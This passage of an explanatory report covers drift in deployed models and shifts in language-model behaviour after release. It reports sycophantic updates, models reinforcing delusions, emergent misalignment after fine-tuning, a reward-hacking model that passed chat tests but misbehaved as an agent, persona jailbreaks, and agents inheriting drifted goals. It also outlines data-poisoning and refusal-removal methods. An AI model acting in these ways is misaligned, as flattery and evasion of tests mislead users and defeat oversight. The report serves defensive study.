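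More recent comparisons are only slightly more encouraging. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on combinations of video, sound, text and other signals. They call the gains over plain training marginal. That description fits sentiment analysis, where the best method scored 66.6% against 65.6%, but less so machine-fault diagnosis, where the best method scored 78.2% against 69.9%. Even there, the best method closed less than a third of the gap between plain training and a model trained on data from the new conditions, which scored 99.9%. One method that did well on kitchen videos came last at diagnosing faults.

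*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (September 2026) likewise found no training objective significantly better than plain training overall. ERM++, a more carefully tuned version of plain training, came closest.

*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) proves that when $P(y\mid x)$ varies across domains, pooling all the data is suboptimal, and a model can do better if it also receives information about the domain. For example, a fraud model that receives the country of a payment as an input can learn a different rule for each country. To handle a new country or a new year, it still needs information that links it to those in the training data.

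The choice of network also affects how much accuracy is lost over time. Holzinger and Colletti (2026) found in *Drift Happens* that convolutional networks, which pick out local details, reached about 93% accuracy on yearbook photos from their training period but lost almost 14 points on later years. A very simple network lost only 7 points, but it was less accurate on average in both periods. It fell from 69% to about 62%, while the convolutional networks still reached 79% on the later photos.

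Large pretrained encoders with frozen weights lost between 8 and 10 points on the same photos. The comparison somewhat favors them because their pretraining images come from recent decades, so even when the yearbook model is trained only on photos up to 1950, its encoder has already been trained on images of later fashions. On research papers, two of the pretrained encoders decayed about twice as much as the other models.

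### Adapting during use

Test-time adaptation changes a model while people are using it, without waiting for correct answers. One common approach shifts some of the weights to reduce the entropy of the model's predictions,

$$H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the model gives to answer $k$. Entropy is low when the model is confident, so this step pulls uncertain predictions towards the likeliest answer.

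Turnbull, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Adaptation For Facial Expression Recognition Under Natural Cross-Dataset Distribution Shifts*, measured improvements of up to 11.34% from test-time adaptation when they moved models between collections of faces. Entropy methods did best on clean new images, and other methods did better when the images were noisier or very different from the training data. An operator would therefore need to know what kind of change had occurred before choosing a method. There is little evidence on how these methods perform over long use, because most tests use artificial image corruptions and at most a few dozen changes in a row, according to the survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026).

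Adaptation can't correct for concept drift without labels. The fraud model already classifies domestic payments as honest with high confidence. After the criminals have switched to domestic payments, reducing the entropy of the model's predictions would increase that confidence without correcting the errors.

### How models decay after release

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested four standard types of model on 32 datasets about hospital waits, flight delays, share prices and weather. They simulated releasing each model at random dates, trained it on the preceding year, and measured how its error grew with its age $dT$:

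$$E_{\text{rel}}(dT)=\frac{\mathrm{MSE}(t_0+dT)}{\mathrm{MSE}(t_0)}$$

MSE is the mean squared error and $t_0$ is the release date, so a value of 2 means the error has doubled. Performance degraded in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. The 91% includes everything from slow decline to sudden failure, so it doesn't show how serious the typical loss was. In one case, a neural network worked well for a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a linear model stayed accurate on the same data.

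Vela and colleagues treat this ageing as separate from drift, partly because they excluded datasets with abrupt changes. But a fixed model's average error can change only if $P(x,y)$ does, so it is safer to conclude that harmful drift can be too subtle to notice in the data.

Clinical studies of particular prediction models show that decay can also go unnoticed when the only measure is AUC, which reflects how well a model ranks patients by risk. *Validation is not enough* compares the performance of clinical AI systems before and after deployment. From the seventh month of use, one system's AUC was 0.78, down from 0.82, and another's was 0.75, down from 0.80. The calibration slope, which is 1 when the spread of the predicted risks is right, fell from about 1 to about 0.7 for both systems. Taken alone, a slope of 0.71 means that a predicted risk of 90% should have been about 83%.

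*Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* reports a similar pattern for a model that predicts severe tooth loss. The researchers froze the model in 2016 and tested it on later rounds of the same US survey. By 2024 its AUC had fallen only slightly, from 0.864 to 0.850, but it predicted about 27% more cases than the survey found. On a different survey, it predicted too few cases.

A bank that blocks every payment with a predicted risk above 3% would be badly affected by such errors, even if the model still ranked payments correctly. The repair can be cheap. Recalibration leaves the model alone and corrects its probabilities $p$ with two numbers fitted to recent cases:

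$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}=a+b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For positive $b$, this keeps the ranking exactly as it was, so it can't recover a loss in AUC.

### Detecting drift

Operators can test for changes in the inputs or in the errors. *A Systems Theoretic Approach to Online Machine Learning* (2024) notes that people usually detect a change in $P(x)$ without labels but typically need them to detect a change in $P(y\mid x)$.

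A simple detector counts some event among $n$ cases and raises an alarm if the count is more than three standard deviations above normal:

$$\text{limit}=np+3\sqrt{np(1-p)}$$

To test its inputs, the bank can count foreign payments. With $n=10{,}000$ and $p=0.1$, it expects 1,000 a day with a standard deviation of 30, so a limit three standard deviations above the expected count is 1,090. The data drift raises the count to 4,000 and sets off the alarm on the first day. The concept drift leaves the count at about 1,000, so it never sets off the alarm, though false alarms can still occur.

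This test can also raise a false alarm. A rush of legitimate foreign orders before Christmas would exceed the limit, although the model would need no correction. Some of the hospital and weather models that Vela and colleagues tested kept their accuracy for years despite visible shifts in the data.

To test for errors, the bank counts fraud among the 9,000 domestic payments that the model let through. It expects 45 cases with a standard deviation of 6.7, so the limit is about 65. The concept drift raises the count to 360, far above the limit. But the bank learns of these frauds only when customers complain. If complete figures take 45 days to arrive, the bank will have missed about 16,200 frauds by the time of the alarm, compared with about 2,000 in a normal 45-day period.

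Small changes take longer to find. If domestic fraud rises from 0.5% to 0.6%, the expected daily count is 54, and only about one day in 16 exceeds the limit. Lowering the limit to two standard deviations would reduce the typical wait to about four days, on top of the 45-day delay, but it would also raise the false alarm rate from about one in 500 days to one in 40. Even with the original limit, a bank that ran 100 such tests at once would get a false alarm about every five days.

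The bank can shorten the delay by paying for labels. If investigators checked 500 randomly chosen domestic payments a day, they would normally find two or three frauds. After the concept drift they would find about 20, and the bank would know within a day. Such a sample would be almost useless for detecting the small rise to 0.6%.

### How often to retrain

Retraining is the usual remedy for drift. Suppose that each retraining, including tests, costs $C$, and that every day of age adds $k$ to the model's daily losses. If the bank retrains every $T$ days, its average daily cost is

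$$\frac{C}{T}+\frac{kT}{2},\qquad\text{which is lowest at}\qquad T=\sqrt{\frac{2C}{k}}$$

With $C=20{,}000$ dollars and $k=100$ dollars, the best retraining interval is 20 days, at a cost of 2,000 dollars a day. Weekly retraining would cost about 3,200 dollars a day and quarterly retraining about 4,700. The formula assumes steady decay, but models can also fail suddenly, so a fixed schedule needs an alarm too.

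The bank also has to decide how much old data to keep. In a weather example from the 2022 study, a network trained on three months of data made larger seasonal errors than one trained on a full year. But a model trained on too much history learns rules that no longer apply. The bank can compromise by giving older records less weight. If the weight halves every three months, a payment from a year ago counts one sixteenth as much as one from today. Because of the 45-day delay, even a model retrained this morning would have no confirmed outcomes for the latest six weeks.

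Every retraining also gives an attacker a new chance to poison the model, even without access to the bank's database. A fraudster can make small payments from his own accounts that share some odd feature, such as an amount ending in 413, and never dispute them. The bank will label them honest, and the next version of the model may then accept stolen-card payments with the same feature. New poisoned data could also restore an old backdoor in a model that the bank had repaired instead of replacing.

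Filtering helps, and so does testing each new version against the old one on a fixed set of trusted cases before release. That set should include tests for bias. Vela and colleagues found that a patient's age and gender could raise the predicted waiting time, lower it or have no effect, depending on when they trained the model. A fairness test passed in spring is therefore weak evidence that a version trained in autumn is fair. Vela and colleagues also report that many high-risk industries, including healthcare, have preferred to avoid automatic retraining.

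### Learning from its own decisions

A model's decisions can determine which outcomes its operator sees. Suppose two groups of customers each make 10,000 payments, and 1% of each group's payments are fraudulent. The bank can review only half of all payments, and it finds fraud only by reviewing them. The first version of the model happens to favour group A slightly.

| | Payments reviewed | Fraud found | Apparent fraud rate |
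|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, group A | 6,000 | 60 | 0.6% |
| Round 1, group B | 4,000 | 40 | 0.4% |
| Round 2, group A | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| Round 2, group B | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The apparent rates are calculated as if every unreviewed payment were honest. After the model is retrained on them, it ranks group A as riskier, and the bank reviews only group A's payments. One round has turned a small, accidental difference into a complete one, although the groups behave identically.

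In the first round, the bank could have avoided the mistake by counting only reviewed payments, which gives a rate of 1% for both groups. This no longer works by the second round, because the bank has no reviewed payments from group B. It needs to keep reviewing a random sample from every group, whatever the model recommends. The random checks that speed up drift detection would also provide this sample.

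Hospitals can face the reverse problem. If a model flags a patient as high-risk and the staff prevent the expected complication, the record shows a high-risk patient with a good outcome. A model retrained on many such records may stop flagging the patients who most need attention, unless the records also show what the staff did. This effect could explain some of the apparent miscalibration in deployed clinical systems.

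Random samples are much more expensive in lending. The bank would have to lend to some people it would otherwise reject, and accept the losses, to learn whether they would have repaid.

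## Can a model's own behaviour be kept from shifting after release?

Hardening can slow some shifts in a released model's behaviour, but it prevents very few. Keeping the weights fixed prevents shifts caused by weight changes, but behaviour can still shift when the surrounding software changes or over a long conversation. No known training method reliably preserves good behaviour once someone trains the model further.

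A model's behaviour can shift after release for three main reasons. The provider may update the model or the product built on it. A customer may fine-tune the model, which can weaken its refusals even where a backdoor survives the same training. A conversation or task may also push the model into unusual behaviour without changing its weights. If the bank runs a chat assistant on a language model rented from a provider, it could easily face all three.

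### Did GPT-4 get worse?

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. They asked each version to think step by step about whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while the older GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a response to the study's first version, argued that the many people who concluded GPT-4 had become less capable were confusing capability with behaviour. A model gets its capabilities from pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat, while developers regularly adjust its behaviour by fine-tuning. A model may also have an ability that a particular prompt doesn't elicit.

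The first version of the study tested only prime numbers. When the critics added 500 composite numbers, they found that the March GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June GPT-4 almost always answered "composite". A model that always answers "composite" scores 0% on primes and 100% on composites without being able to tell them apart.

The revised study uses 500 primes and 500 composites, so a model would get the June score of about 51% by nearly always giving the same answer. The March score of 84% is harder to explain as guessing. The choice of composites may account for much of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites in their range, more than half of which are even and therefore easy to recognise. The critics excluded every number with a factor below 30.

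Between March and June, GPT-4 changed how it responded to the instruction to think step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. The instruction raised accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% in March but made almost no difference in June. An application that relied on the instruction would have stopped working properly, as the critics acknowledge, even though these results don't show that GPT-4 had lost an ability.

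### Updates that passed their tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

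OpenAI's own evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and the company released the update. It began restoring the previous version three days after completing the rollout.

Changes to the software around a model can also shift its behaviour, even when the model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about Claude Code in March and April 2026 to three such changes. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep answers short. Companies that used the same models through Anthropic's programming interface (API) were unaffected.

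Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. The instruction about short answers had passed several weeks of internal testing, and a 3% drop showed up only later, on one evaluation in a broader set.

### Fixed versions

The bank can reduce its exposure to updates by requesting a fixed version of the model, often called a snapshot. A general model name does not offer this protection. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that the name "deepseek-chat" referred to ten successive releases over nineteen months.

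*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) shows how much a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. It compares two rounds of simulated conversations with ChatGPT-5 in which the user showed signs of delusional thinking or believed conspiracy theories. In August 2025, harmful behaviours such as reinforcing delusions outnumbered helpful ones by about ten to one. By October, helpful behaviours outnumbered harmful ones by a similar ratio. The exact ratios are uncertain because the comparison used only 14 opening prompts and the August results came from an earlier project.

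All nine model providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offered version identifiers, but only five documented identifiers that a customer could use to stay on a fixed version. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one described in its safety evaluation. Such verification is technically possible, at least for some services. Replicate, a company that hosts models, identifies each deployment by a hash, which works like the checksum used to check a backup copy.

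A fixed version may also behave differently between hosts. For example, Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service does not. Providers also retire old versions eventually, so the bank will have to switch.

### Testing each new version

Before switching models, the bank should run a regression test. *GenAIOps for GenAI Model-Agility* (2025) describes this as checking whether an application behaves the same for its users before and after the model changes. The bank could keep a fixed set of 500 customer questions and compare the old and new models' answers.

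In ordinary software, a different output usually points to a fault. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) argues that language models need a different approach to testing, because correctness can mean different things in different applications, small changes in a prompt can alter the result, and the same model may answer the same prompt differently each time.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, addresses the last problem by first comparing two samples from the same model. This null test measures how much apparent change is noise. Kaplan cites self-disagreement rates of 2.8% and 7.0% for the OpenAI models in the ChatGPT study. At 7%, about 35 of the bank's 500 answers would change even without an update.

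Detecting a change in the rate of a rare fault takes a much larger test. Suppose the rate of harmful answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. With 1,000 answers from each version, the bank would expect 4 harmful answers before and 9 after, a difference that could easily be chance. With 10,000 from each, it would expect 40 and 90, which would be strong evidence of a change.

The bank also has to know when to run the test, because providers don't announce every change. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, describe a cheap alarm. Some services return the log-probabilities of the likeliest next tokens along with an answer. The monitor sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and repeats this ten times. It does the same at a later date and calculates

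$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\big|$$

where $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average log-probabilities of token $i$ in the two rounds, and $n$ is the number of different tokens returned. These values fluctuate even if the model stays the same. The monitor therefore divides the 20 results into two random groups many times and counts how often a random division gives a value at least as large as $S$. If that rarely happens, the service has probably changed.

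In tests on five small models, the method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, though changes made through adapters were harder to find. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with at least $146 for the two methods they tested it against. But the method can't distinguish a harmful update from a harmless change of hardware, and only 23% of the services they could reach on a large marketplace returned log-probabilities. The bank can use the method to decide when to run its regression test, but not as a replacement for that test.

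### Fine-tuning and the loss of refusals

A bank that fine-tunes a model decides what to teach it but can't easily control what else changes. As Kaplan recounts, Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that even entirely harmless training data can weaken a model's safety training (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*).

The fine-tuning data may explain this. If the bank fine-tunes its assistant on 5,000 answered questions about mortgages, none of the examples rewards a refusal. The model may learn to answer whatever it receives, as the backdoored models that gave insults probably did. Adding some refusals to the mortgage data should help, but the bank would still have to test the model on harmful requests, which a test of mortgage knowledge would not include.

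Someone can deliberately remove a model's refusals with little data. In the dummy-backdoor experiments, 200 harmful examples were enough to plant a working jailbreak.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can make a model answer requests it should refuse. It can also cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes between these two problems.

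Betley and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025, after fine-tuning models to write insecure code that the prompts had not asked for. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the models also gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in situations unrelated to programming. Models trained on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the prompt presented as teaching material. Since the code was insecure with or without the teaching context, the models seem to have responded to what the examples implied about the programmer's intentions, not just to the code.

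The effect is often small. Kaplan cites tests of nine open models in which training on insecure code raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0.07% to 0.68%. Asking for answers in a structured data format doubled the rate. Insecure code had relatively little effect on Qwen 2.5 models, but harmful medical advice did make a small one misaligned, so a developer can't conclude from one dataset that a model is resistant.

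Researchers disagree about why such narrow training has broad effects. One explanation, which *Follow the Gradient* reviews, is that becoming harmful in general is easier to learn than being harmful only in one kind of task. The general solution fits the training data with lower loss and is more stable. Another researcher, cited by Kaplan, thinks the training mainly wears away existing safety behaviour instead of adding anything new.

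*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) notes several ways to realign a misaligned model quickly. But good test results after realignment can be misleading. Kaplan describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks and then became misaligned in other areas. Further safety training on chat prompts made it look aligned in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent, which the training had not covered.

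### When reasoning hides the shift

Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful, then tested whether the models sought extra resources or power, accepted human oversight and refused harmful requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't reason before it answers, both the internal activity and the answers shifted as the share of harmful advice increased.

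Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons before it answers, showed the same steady internal shift. But its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice until three quarters of its training data was harmful, and the change became visible in them at 90%. When Kaplan switched off the reasoning, its answers shifted steadily as the harmful share rose.

A few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the shift. Meaningless text in place of the reasoning seemed to hide about half as much. The model's written reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers, so it wasn't planning harmful acts and then concealing them.

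This result comes from one reasoning model with deliberately harmful training, so the effect may differ in larger models. Still, a bank could approve its assistant with reasoning switched on, then shorten the reasoning to save money and expose a fault that did not appear in testing, so it should test both settings. Kaplan also found that the shifts were concentrated in particular traits, so they might not show up in a single overall score.

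### Limits on fine-tuning

The simplest way to reduce these side effects is to train less. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned on unrelated questions, so stopping early could avoid much of the damage. For GPT-4o, lowering the learning rate to 3% of the original eliminated 76.5% of the misalignment and preserved 97.7% of task performance. This approach may work less well on harder tasks, which might need more training.

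A developer can also penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights and $\theta$ for the new ones. The KL divergence measures how much the two models' answer probabilities differ on prompts $x$ from outside the task. If $\beta$ is too high, the model can't learn the task, and if it is too low, the penalty has little effect. The penalty protects only behaviour that the chosen prompts bring out, so the bank's prompts should include harmful requests as well as ordinary conversation.

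These methods help an honest customer avoid an accident, but they don't stop someone who downloads an open model and wants it to be harmful, because that person can leave them out.

### Safeguards against hostile fine-tuning

Tamper-resistant training tries to protect a model before its release. The developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the original weights so that the model would still be safe afterwards. A general form of the objective is

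$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{useful}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(a(\theta))\big]$$

where $a(\theta)$ is the set of weights that results from a simulated attack $a$. The first term keeps the model useful, and the second is low if the attacked model stays safe. This is similar to adversarial training, except that the simulated attacker changes the weights instead of the input.

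Its weakness is also similar. A real attacker can choose data, a learning rate or a longer training run that the simulation did not include. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a crisis in the evaluation of such defences, because each project uses its own attacks, assumptions and measures. A strong result in one paper may therefore hold only for the attacks tried there. TamperBench offers a common test and applies nine attacks to 21 open models.

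Refusal training teaches a model not to use dangerous knowledge it has, and fine-tuning can undo this. If the developer filters dangerous material out of the data before pretraining, an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge as well. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) studies this filtering alongside circuit-breaking, which trains a model to disrupt its own internal activity when it starts to produce harmful content. It concludes that both are useful safeguards for open models but that attackers can still break them.

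Filtering training data makes the most sense for specialised knowledge, such as how to make a weapon. It probably does much less against emergent misalignment, since a model needs no rare information to deceive a user or give reckless advice. The developer also has to decide what to filter out before the most expensive stage of training begins, so filtering is not a practical way to repair a finished model.

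Developers seldom report how well their open models resist hostile fine-tuning. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss appears to be the only frontier open model whose developer reported pre-release tests of this.

### Persona drift in conversations

A model's behaviour can also shift during a conversation, with no change to its weights. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (*The Assistant Axis*, 2026) studied this in three open models with 27 to 70 billion weights. They worked from the premise that a model can play many characters, and that developers train it to play one, a helpful assistant.

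To find out how the models represent this character, Lu and colleagues had them play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. Five instructions for each role and 240 questions gave 1,200 answers per role. They discarded answers in which the model didn't play the role and averaged the activations over the rest. They also averaged the activations from the model's ordinary answers to the same questions. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the ordinary average and the mean of the role averages:

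$$v=\bar h_{\text{assistant}}-\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar h_r$$

Here $\bar h_r$ is the average for role $r$, and $R$ is the number of roles. When $v$ is scaled to length one, $v^{\top}h$ measures how close an activation $h$ is to the assistant's usual state. Pushing activations towards the assistant end made harmful answers less common, so the direction affects behaviour and doesn't just correlate with it.

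Lu and colleagues then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the assistant character when they helped with programming or writing, but drifted away from it when the user was emotionally vulnerable or asked about the model's own consciousness. In one conversation, Qwen 3 32B ended up encouraging a user's delusions about AI, although the user had mentioned that family members were worried.

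The content of a conversation may matter more than its length. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from its previous answer. Practical questions could bring a model back towards its usual character.

Moving away from the assistant character makes harm more likely, but doesn't always cause it. The correlation between a model's position and its rate of harmful answers on the next turn was between 0.39 and 0.52. The angel and demon characters were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon was more harmful.

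### Limiting activations

Activation capping keeps the model from moving too far along this axis. At each chosen layer, it replaces the activation $h$ with

$$h'=h-v\,\min\big(v^{\top}h-\tau,\;0\big)$$

where $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. If $\tau$ is 5 and the activation's position is 2, the edit adds $3v$ and raises the position to 5. If the position is already 7, nothing changes. Ordinary answers therefore need less correction than they would if the method always pushed the model towards the assistant.

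Lu and colleagues tried several thresholds and groups of layers on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The best settings reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on jailbreaks that assign the model a persona. They did not lower performance on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. In replayed conversations, the capped models also stopped encouraging delusions and responded better to users in distress.

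A 60% reduction still leaves many harmful answers. Without capping, these jailbreaks worked 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so with capping they would still work roughly 26% to 35% of the time. The reduction may also be slightly overstated, because Lu and colleagues chose the settings that did best on these tests. The experiments used simulated users and did not include frontier models or models that reason before answering.

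*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) adds that thresholds set using English don't transfer to other languages. A bank whose customers write in several languages would have to calibrate the cap for each language. It would also need access to the model's activations, which a company that rents a model through an API usually doesn't have. Like the activation edit for hiring bias, the cap suppresses the fault only while it is applied.

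### Goal drift in agents

Agents face a related problem because they may spend hours on one task, reading messages and documents that pull them away from it. In a 2025 technical report on goal drift, Arike and colleagues showed that agents can move away from their original goal over long tasks when something in their surroundings pushes them towards another.

Newer models resist this pressure better, but they can still inherit drift from other agents. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximise profits for an imaginary hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation. Recent models largely kept to this goal under pressure, but when given the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued in the wrong direction.

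This could easily happen at a bank that uses a cheap model for routine work and passes difficult cases to a better one. The bank would miss the problem if it tested the better model only from a fresh start. It could pass on the original instructions and the verified facts instead of the full record, though *Inherited Goal Drift* doesn't establish that this would be enough.

An agent that never drifts isn't necessarily safe. If its goal is wrong or someone has tampered with its instructions, persistence makes it more dangerous. *Inherited Goal Drift* points out that deceptive agents currently pose less risk because they can't pursue a goal steadily.

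### Choosing between prevention and testing

The most complete way to prevent shifts is to keep the weights fixed and run the model on one's own computers with unchanged software. This rules out silent updates but gives up improvements, and it does nothing about inherited goals or drift during conversations. Activation capping keeps a model's activations from falling below a chosen value along one axis, which makes some harmful behaviour less common but does not rule it out.

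Gentler fine-tuning, filtered data and tamper-resistant training can slow the loss of safety behaviour or make it harder to cause. The resulting model still needs testing, because fine-tuning can change its other behaviour even when it performs its new task perfectly. Customers depend even more on tests when a provider updates the model, because they have no say in the training.

The bank should therefore repeat its tests after any change to the model, its instructions, its reasoning setting or the surrounding software. It should test the complete product, score each trait separately, and include agent tasks if the model performs any. These tests will catch only the faults the bank has chosen to measure. To limit the harm from others, it can release each change to a few customers first and keep the old version ready. It should read those customers' conversations as well as their ratings,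 because the users who tried OpenAI's sycophantic update liked it.
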